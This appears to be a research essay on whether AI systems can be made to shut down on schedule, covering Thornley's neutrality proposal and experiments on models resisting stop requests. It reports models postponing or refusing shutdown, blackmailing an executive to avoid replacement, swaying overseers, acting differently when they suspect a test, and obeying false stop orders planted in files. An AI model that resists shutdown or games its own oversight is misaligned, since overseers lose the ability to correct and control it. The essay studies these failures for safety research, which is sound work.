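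Rewarding the steward for steps towards shutdown could give it a reason to keep running. Designers might offer such rewards because the final stop is so hard to train. Suppose the steward earns 1 point for each of twenty ministries it hands over and 5 points for the final stop. If it can take a ministry back and hand it over again every month, six months of this earns it more than stopping would, and it can continue indefinitely. Subtracting a point whenever it takes a ministry back would end the cycle. The designers would also need to fix the list of ministries in advance, or the steward might create new ones in year 49 just to hand them over.

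### No preference about length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training an AI so that it neither wants to continue nor wants to stop. He calls a possible life of the agent, from its start to its shutdown, a trajectory. His condition is called POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", and has two parts:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
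- It lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. A POST agent that likes paperclips would reliably choose a five-year life with 100 paperclips over a five-year life with 90. But it would choose at random between a five-year life with 100 paperclips and a six-year life with a million, and would still do so however much either life was improved. This is one of the preferential gaps that an ordinary numerical score can't represent.

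An agent in the real world can rarely choose exactly how long it will live. Any action will probably leave some chance that it shuts down sooner or later than it expects, so it chooses between lotteries over different lengths of life. Thornley argues that a competent POST agent won't give anything up to change the odds. He compares it to a customer who wins a free ice cream and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. If she has no preference among the flavours, she won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Thornley calls the same attitude to length of life "neutrality", and proves that it follows from POST and some further conditions.

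In one of his examples, an agent can allow people to shut it down after one step or spend a paperclip on resisting:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it lasts one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it lasts two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that it lasts two steps | 10% | 90% |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser decides by the last row, so it resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it an extra paperclip in both cases, so it allows shutdown. The main attraction of the proposal is that this works even though the agent cares only about paperclips, so designers can get the agent's other goals wrong and still be able to switch it off.

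Neutrality alone doesn't settle cases where one option is better for a short life and the other for a long one. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up how well an option does at each length of life and ignores the option's effect on how likely each length is. The agent behaves like a person who is certain she can't affect when she will die, and who would therefore still save for old age but wouldn't hire a bodyguard.

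Neutrality could resolve the conflict between leaving on time and caring about what follows. The steward that refused to leave expected a better future under its own rule and lost only 2 points by resisting. A neutral steward would compare resisting with not resisting for each date on which it might stop. It would lose 2 points by resisting whatever the date, so it wouldn't resist. Its concern for the future could still affect how it ranks lives of the same length, so it would have a reason to leave the granaries full, and also to leave an unamendable constitution.

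### Training for neutrality

To train agents this way, Thornley and colleagues reward them for varying the length of their lives. An agent plays the same small game many times without being able to remember which lengths it has already chosen. Each time it picks up a coin of value c, its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the present round, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a life of this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the longer of two lengths in its first two rounds. In the third round, the multiplier is 0.9 if it chooses the longer length again and about 1.11 if it switches. Because it can't remember what it chose, it can't alternate on purpose, and the best it can do is choose at random and then collect as many coins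 as possible.

Thornley and colleagues first tried this on very simple agents that learned one game at a time. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then tested whether the behaviour carries over to games an agent has never seen. They used two measures. For a policy π, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions,

Neutrality(π) = −Σ P(L = l) log₂ P(L = l)

Usefulness(π) = Σ P(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l)

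Both sums run over the possible lengths l. L is the length of the agent's life, C is the value of the coins it collects, and "max" marks the best any policy could do in a life of that length. With two lengths available, Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them nine times out of ten, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

The games took place on grids of up to five squares by five, with walls, coins and a button that delayed shutdown. Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 grids, using two standard reinforcement-learning methods called PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of a similar choice. For example, the model could collect a coin worth 2 without pressing the delay button or a coin worth 4 after pressing it. The 1,000 test descriptions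 used coins of higher value than any in training. These are the average test results over five runs:

| Agent | Training reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | For varied lengths | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | For varied lengths | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Language model | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Language model | For varied lengths | 1.000 | 0.966 |

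Cullen and colleagues report that, in individual choices, the model with the new reward pressed the button and took the better coin 436 times out of 1,000. The remaining 564 times, it left the button alone and took the other coin. The ordinary model pressed the button every time. The grid agents with the new reward also scored higher on Usefulness than the ordinary agents, although the ordinary agents had done better on the training grids. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that choosing at random may have kept the agents from relying too heavily on details of the training grids.

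Another test came closer to actual resistance. The language models could either influence a human overseer, which brought a higher expected reward but reduced human oversight, or choose an option that kept the oversight and gave more reward for any given length of life. The ordinary models influenced the overseer in 91 per cent of cases, and the models trained to be neutral about length did so in 47 per cent. This is a large improvement, but a neutral model should never have influenced the overseer. Cullen and colleagues have yet to test whether training on choices between definite lengths produces neutrality when the outcomes are uncertain, and the argument for safety depends on it doing so.

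### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that agents trained in this way give up too much. Suppose an agent's life lasts two steps, and pressing a button extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button because it can collect more coins in five steps. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. Both can still get a perfect Usefulness score, because that measure compares an agent only with others that live equally long. If the short life yields 2 points and the long one 6, the ordinary agent averages 6 and the neutral one 4. If the long life yields 1,000, the averages are 1,000 and 501, and the gap can grow without limit.

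Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not the authorities jail him, he would rather have kept the money. The mistake is to ignore that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley has discussed a similar case, about paying a shady character to protect your car, and would probably answer that the tax-dodger is mistaken only because he prefers freedom to jail. A POST agent has no preference between a long life and a short one, so it isn't mistaken by its own standards. That is true, but Thorstad's objection is about the people who use the agent, who may well care how long it keeps working.

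Thornley could add that a neutral agent can still plan ahead outside these games. In one of his examples, the agent can earn its owner 1 dollar at the first step, or invest and earn 3 dollars at the second if it is still running. Taking the dollar earns 1 whether the agent runs for one step or two, while investing earns 0 if it runs for one step and 3 if it runs for two. Adding the totals for both lengths gives 2 for taking the dollar and 3 for investing, so an agent with Neutrality+ invests.

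Thornley concedes that the agent may also be reckless. Suppose it can earn 1 dollar honestly or steal 2, and will earn another 100 at the next step if nobody shuts it down. Stealing makes shutdown 99 per cent likely, while honest work makes it 1 per cent likely. On average the owner gets 100 dollars from honest work and 3 from theft. But whenever shutdown comes, theft earns a dollar more than honest work would have by then, so the agent steals. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down, retrain it to dislike stealing and start again. A steward's users might not be able to do this. If they installed it to get them through fifty dangerous years, a reckless decision in year 3 that forced them to remove it would defeat the purpose, even if it didn't resist removal.

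Thorstad's example is weaker after T. A steward that ran for longer might well do more good, but people who set an end date have decided to forgo that good. His objection then applies mainly to the years of the mandate, when a neutral steward wouldn't give up anything to prevent an unnecessary early shutdown. It would still protect itself from other damage, because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal. A neutral robot can take care to avoid traffic, and a neutral steward could protect its computers from floods. But it wouldn't spend money to keep an enemy from getting control of the signal, so people would have to guard the signal themselves.

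### Stopping when nobody makes it stop

An agent that chooses at random between different lengths of operation might also choose at random whether to overrun. Suppose that at the end of year 50 the steward can choose to run for any whole number of years from 0 to 100, is certain to get whatever it picks, and gives up nothing by running longer. The policy with the highest Neutrality score gives each of the 101 options an equal chance, so the steward has about a 1 per cent chance of stopping on time and overruns by an average of 50 years.

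Thornley replies that a competent agent can never be certain how long it will last, so it will be choosing between lotteries, and then even a small loss is decisive. Suppose the steward must corrupt a clerk to overrun, and the effort would lose it 0.01 points. That would leave it worse off whichever year it stops, so it doesn't corrupt the clerk. It gives no weight to the 30 points it might earn in the following century.

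If overrunning takes no resources, though, neutrality gives the steward no reason to stop. If stopping takes effort, a neutral steward will tend to overrun, because it won't spend resources to shorten its life any more than to lengthen it. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown nearly always uses up resources, which is plausible when somebody is trying to press a button. But when the end is a calendar date and nobody comes to cut the power, the steward can overrun by simply carrying on. Designers would therefore have to arrange for it to stop unless it spends significant resources to continue, for example by letting its authority lapse at T and making that authority hard to restore.

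An AI can also resist shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines a neutral agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its shutdown button. He recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance, though a steward that has been building for fifty years could block many of them.

A stranger exception arises if the steward would treat its own survival as evidence of its power. It may reason that, if it resists and is still running next year, it must be more powerful than it thought and can expect a better year. Resisting may then look worthwhile when it considers the longer life, even though it wastes effort. Thornley answers that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so such an agent would make only a feeble attempt. In his example, the attempt raises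 its chance of surviving from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent.

### Successors and further learning

None of these proposals automatically covers the helpers that a steward creates. Compensation is the weakest here, because the steward is compensated for its own shutdown whether or not its helpers stop. Goldstein and Robinson are more hopeful about shutdown-seeking AIs. They argue that an AI designing a helper faces the same risk of losing control as people do, and may also make its helper want to shut down. But, as with the fixed-date steward, the AI has that reason only until it shuts down, unless a helper might later turn it back on.

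Thornley's agents have an advantage because the easiest way for an AI to make a capable helper is to copy itself, and the copies would also be neutral. Making a helper that isn't neutral would probably require a separate training process, which people could watch for. Neutral copies won't sacrifice anything to resist being switched off, but somebody still has to switch them off, or the copies' authority has to expire.

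A neutral agent may also build a helper that resists shutdown on its behalf. In Thornley's version, an agent is waiting for a coin toss that will decide how much it can earn later. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will prevent shutdown if the result is favourable. The robot makes a long life more likely to be a profitable one, which raises the agent's expected earnings in a long life from 2.5 to about 3.33. Once the coin has landed, a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to resist, so the danger comes only from arrangements it makes in advance. Thornley expects these to take enough resources to discourage it in practice, but a steward with fifty years' notice has an unusually long time to make them with few resources.

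The steward will also go on learning throughout its mandate, so a payment officials fixed in advance would go out of date. Compensation can keep up with new facts only if it uses the steward's own estimates. A steward that wants to shut down would try to keep that goal, since losing it would make shutdown less likely, and Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might resist people's attempts to change it. That protects the goal from deliberate changes, but they admit that their design doesn't help if an AI's desires change by themselves. Conitzer likewise worries that a sufficiently capable AI might begin to value its own survival for its own sake.

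Another worry about neutrality is that an agent with gaps in its preferences could be exploited. A series of trades might leave it paying for something it could have had for free, and it might fill in the gaps to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. Learning might also make a neutral steward safer in one respect, because the more it knows about its own power, the less it can learn by surviving.

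More training is a greater risk to a steward's neutrality than more knowledge. Every agent that Cullen and colleagues trained with an ordinary reward ended up with a Neutrality of zero. A steward that kept learning from ordinary rewards might therefore gradually lose its neutrality, although they didn't test this. Designers couldn't easily renew it during the mandate, because Cullen and colleagues' method needs an agent that lives many short lives and can't remember how long the earlier ones lasted.

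## How do present AI systems behave when told to stop?

Cullen and colleagues found that training a model to have no preference about how long it runs made it less likely to give something up to influence its shutdown. Companies train the models they sell in more ordinary ways and don't give them objectives that end on a date. Several groups of researchers have tested whether these models stop when told to, usually mid-task.

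### 63,000 requests to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) built their tests from records of AI agents at work. They cut a record off partway through, added a request to shut down, and had a model continue from there. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask for a check that the request carried the operator's digital signature. They counted a reply as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or carried on with the task.

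The records came from three datasets: SWE-bench Verified (bugs reported in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (difficult command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent). The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each dataset and interrupted each one at ten points, using six kinds of request at every point. Across seven models, this made 63,000 tests.

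One request simply told the model to stop. The others announced an emergency halt by a human overseer, a failure elsewhere that needed the computing resources, a signal from a scheduler, the cancellation of the task, or a budget that was 95 per cent spent. These are the percentages of non-compliant replies:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
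| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Most of the non-compliance came from Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Qwen failed to comply thirteen times as often on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench, so a model that complies on one kind of work may not comply on another. Part of that difference may come from the reply formats and scoring rules, which varied across the three test sets.

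The table also leaves out replies in which the model neither stopped nor visibly carried on, such as empty or garbled ones. They made up another 2.4 per cent of replies on SWE-bench, 6.0 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.9 per cent on SWE-chat. Fable 5 has a perfect score on Terminal-Bench in the table, but it gave no usable answer 6.1 per cent of the time. DeepSeek gave no usable answer 20 per cent of the time and stopped in only 71.5 per cent of tests. These replies may be errors rather than refusals to stop, but either would be a problem for officials who needed a steward to be off by midnight.

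Models from the same company can also differ widely. In a smaller test that used only the plain, unsigned request to stop, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to comply on 44 per cent of 50 SWE-bench tasks. Three other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, complied every time.

### Scheduled stops and cancelled tasks

The scheduler's signal is the closest of the six requests to a scheduled expiry. In it, the model receives a message that a shutdown signal has gone out and that the model must end immediately. But the message arrives without warning, while a steward would have known its expiry date for fifty years.

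On Terminal-Bench, models failed to comply with the scheduler's signal 6.4 per cent of the time, more often than with any other request. The rate was 16.8 per cent for Qwen, 11.3 per cent for Kimi and 11.0 per cent for DeepSeek, while none of Fable 5's replies counted as non-compliant. The overall rates were lower on SWE-bench (1.0 per cent) and SWE-chat (1.2 per cent), where other requests had higher rates.

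Models gave different reasons for carrying on depending on the request. On Terminal-Bench, when the request reported a failure elsewhere, about 71 per cent of non-compliant replies described the request as suspicious. When it was a scheduler's signal, 23 per cent did so, and in 48 per cent the model put its task first. On SWE-chat, the model put its task first in 70 per cent of non-compliant replies to the scheduler. So when models resisted a scheduled stop, they often seem to have believed the signal and still preferred to work. One possible explanation is that a scheduler's signal, like a steward's end date, gives no reason for stopping, so the model has nothing to weigh against the unfinished task.

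The request cancelling the task had the lowest rate of non-compliance on all three sets, between 0.3 and 1.1 per cent. It told the model that the people who wanted the work had called it off and that nobody would use its changes. This request most closely resembles a time-bounded objective reaching its end date, because it removes the reason to continue. The result fits the theoretical prediction that an AI with nothing left to gain won't resist, but it is weak support because the six requests differed in several ways at once, including tone and stated source. In runs without signatures, non-compliance was even lower for the human overseer's halt than for the cancellation.

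### Telling a real request from a forged one

A model that receives an unexpected order to stop has some reason to doubt it, because agents read web pages and files written by strangers, who can hide false instructions in them. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave each model the fingerprint of the trusted operator's key and a way to have the order's signature checked.

To see how much this mattered, they also ran the tests with no signature and no way to check one. In those runs they counted every reply other than a stop as non-compliant, including the garbled replies that they had set aside in the main tests. Counting both sets of runs in the stricter way gives a fairer comparison. These are the percentages of Terminal-Bench replies in which the model did not stop:

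| Model | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5 | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1 | 5.9 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7 | 0.3 |

Six of the seven models stopped more reliably when the request carried a signature they could check. The seventh, DeepSeek, stopped far less reliably with signatures, perhaps because the stricter reply format confused it. Signatures had an especially large effect on Grok's response to scheduled stops, cutting its failure rate from 34 per cent to 2.2 per cent. Grok's failure rate for the other requests was at most 6 per cent even without signatures.

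Biyani and colleagues then planted false requests to stop, which the models should have ignored, in files and query results that the models read during their work. Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 false requests, Grok for 15 and GPT-5.6-Sol for 12, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. The most obedient models were therefore also the easiest to fool. A steward with no reliable way to check the date would likewise have to risk either ignoring a real expiry or leaving office because an enemy had forged one.

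A signature removes doubt about who sent the request, but the model may still not comply. The model had already verified the signature in 61 per cent of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, but in only 11 per cent of those on Terminal-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply in 1.8 per cent of the cases where it had verified the signature and 28.7 per cent of the rest. These figures don't prove that checking made Qwen more likely to comply, because Qwen chose when to check and may have done so mostly when it was already likely to stop.

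### Unfinished work

A separate AI model sorted the reasons that the seven models stated for not stopping. These are its results, as percentages of the non-compliant replies:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
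| Agrees to stop but chooses "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Reads the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

The models that chose to postpone while agreeing to stop probably picked the wrong option by mistake. These cases make up nearly half of the non-compliance with the plain request on SWE-chat, so the figures for that set overstate real resistance.

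A few models took an order to stop as a reason to hurry. After receiving a budget warning with an instruction to cease all activity, Kimi wrote that it had to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Budget warnings were the most widely ignored requests in the runs without signatures. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 failed to stop for 70 per cent of them. An end date could have the same effect on a steward, which might rush its projects through in the last weeks of year 50 instead of handing them over.

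In another case, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because it had finished its work but not yet submitted it. Such non-compliance became more common late in a SWE-bench task, rising from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of the record to 1.2 per cent in the last. For the scheduler's signal alone, it rose from 0.2 to 2.7 per cent. The fixed-date steward was supposed to do the opposite and resist less as the end approached.

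The two patterns don't contradict each other, since a coding agent near the end of a task has yet to achieve its main result. Non-compliance also didn't rise everywhere. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked near the middle and then fell, largely because Qwen grew less suspicious, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed. But a steward will always have some projects that are almost finished, including on the last night of year 50. If training on many short tasks had given it a strong habit of finishing what it starts, it might keep working past its expiry to complete a hospital, even though its objective gave no points for one that opened in year 51.

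A model's stated reasons may also be misleading, because they need not match what caused its behaviour. On SWE-bench, more than half of the non-compliant replies gave no reason.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

An earlier experiment produced far higher rates of resistance. Thorstad describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

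An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate of resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the instruction added that the model should shut down even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

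Thorstad gives several reasons not to read much into this. It was one study of one task, no serious harm was at stake, and only one of the thirteen models kept resisting at a high rate once it had instructions to comply. He is right that this is little evidence about catastrophes, but it is better evidence about whether a steward might overstay without causing one. Without instructions to comply, two of the models resisted most of the time, even though they had only a few maths problems to gain by staying on.

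Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to know why the models resisted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, describe their tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a close copy of this setup. They used a stricter standard, under which anything except immediately triggering the shutdown counted as non-compliance. These are the results from 1,000 runs of each version:

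| What the model knew | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and should comply | 84% |
| Shutting down took priority over the task, and how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

The model's written reasoning suggested that it didn't comply because its instructions didn't make clear whether solving the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. The reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was a puzzle to solve. This happened in 89 per cent of the runs in which the model had advance warning and still didn't comply. With the clearer instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 of their runs each.

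In the version most relevant to a steward, the model was asked to shut down only after it had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, with no special instruction about priorities. An AI whose objective has expired is in much the same position, because it has no task left for a shutdown to interrupt.

Even so, seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs doesn't rule out occasional resistance. If a model resisted in 0.3 per cent of runs, about one in twenty experiments of 1,000 runs would still record none. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their instructions would work elsewhere, and they think resistance could return in a modified setup. They conclude only that this experiment provides little evidence about whether models value survival for its own sake.

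Readers of the post disagreed about how reassuring this is. One argued that the models had still worked out that shutdown would interfere with their task, but gave more weight to following instructions. On this view, a model doesn't need a lasting wish to survive, because it can work out the same reason to stay on in each new task, and longer and harder training may strengthen that kind of reasoning.

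A member of the DeepMind team agreed that this was possible but thought it less worrying than a goal that a model carries from one task to the next. If people can set a model's goal in plain words, they can also tell it that stopping comes first. That may be a good defence for an assistant that starts afresh each day, but it would be weaker for a steward that had acquired goals during training or over decades in office, since an instruction might not override those goals.

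### A shutdown at five o'clock

Unlike these models, a model in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) knew when it would have to stop, though only a few hours or minutes in advance. While managing the email of a fictional company, it learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and replace it, and that the executive was having an affair. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, and its replacement would have a different goal.

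Anthropic tested sixteen models 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Instructions that forbade using personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's rate to 37 per cent. Clear instructions were much more effective in the maths test. None of the models blackmailed anyone when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals.

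A second version gave the model no goal and described the replacement as an improved system with the same priorities. The earlier argument about successor systems implies that an AI has little to lose by stopping if something else will carry on its work. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80 per cent to zero, as this argument predicts, but Claude Opus 4's fell only to 86 per cent. Some models' reasoning expressed doubt that the replacement really had the same priorities, and other models' reasoning treated their own survival as important without much argument. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, from bad reasoning or from suspicion of the setup.

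The scenario was extremely artificial. Anthropic's researchers had adjusted it until two of their own models misbehaved often, and they had removed the honest ways of objecting. For example, they implied that the other directors could not be reached and that talking to the executive had already failed. The results show that the models could act this way under pressure, but not how often they would do so in real use.

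Anthropic has since changed its training. Its *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has completed this test without blackmail, a very large improvement on 96 per cent. But Anthropic's earlier report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, says that the model often said it was being tested when given an expanded version of the same scenarios. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the result to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

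A model can behave very differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the five o'clock scenario was real. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. A model may not believe what it writes, but the gap suggests that tests can make models look safer than they are.

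Biyani and colleagues looked for tests that would be harder to recognise. They asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that a record came from a test. The estimates averaged about 0.95 for SWE-bench records and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench records once the shutdown request was included, and 0.79 for SWE-chat records. Records of ordinary use averaged 0.81. Real sessions may therefore be the best available material for such tests, although these estimates don't measure whether the tested models themselves recognised a test.

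### Testing an objective that ends

All these models were pursuing tasks that somebody had just given them, and none had an objective that ended on a set date, so the results can't confirm or refute the theory about such objectives. Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only whether a model obeys a request once it arrives. A model that talked its operator out of sending one would still get a perfect score. A steward with fifty years' notice would have far more opportunity to do that than a coding agent halfway through a repair.

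Researchers could test the theory directly on a small scale. They could train one copy of a model on the fixed-date objective, to run a simulated warehouse for 50 days, and a second copy to earn points for as long as the warehouse exists. Both copies would know from the first day that their authority ended on day 50. The researchers would have to vary the length of the term in training so that the first copy learned to attend to the date instead of counting steps. They would also have to continue some training runs past the date so that the two objectives produced different rewards.

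The researchers would then offer each copy chances to avoid being stopped, at various prices and on various days. Suppose a day under the model's control is worth 0.3 points more to it than a day under somebody else's, and that the second copy expects to last for another 100 days after day 50 if nobody stops it. The most that each should be willing to pay, in points, is

| Objective | End of day 10 | End of day 30 | End of day 50 |
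|---|---|---|---|
| Stops counting after day 50 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Never stops counting | 42 | 36 | 30 |

If the first copy's price fell to zero on schedule, that would be good evidence that a model can learn an end date and act on it. If the price stayed level, the model would probably have learned something else. If the price rose whenever a large order was almost ready to ship, a habit of finishing tasks would explain this better than the model's objective would.

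Watching whether the first copy stopped on day 50 would reveal much less, because it might carry on out of indifference. If each extra day carried a small charge, an indifferent model would stop, while one that still cared about day 51 might pay to continue. The researchers should also check whether the model had left programs running or shown anyone else how to run the warehouse.

The test would need many runs. Three hundred runs without an overstay would rule out only overstay rates above about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Many of the runs should use records from real warehouses, so that the model is less likely to recognise the test. Even then, the model might stop on time only because it expected its trainers to start it again the next morning.
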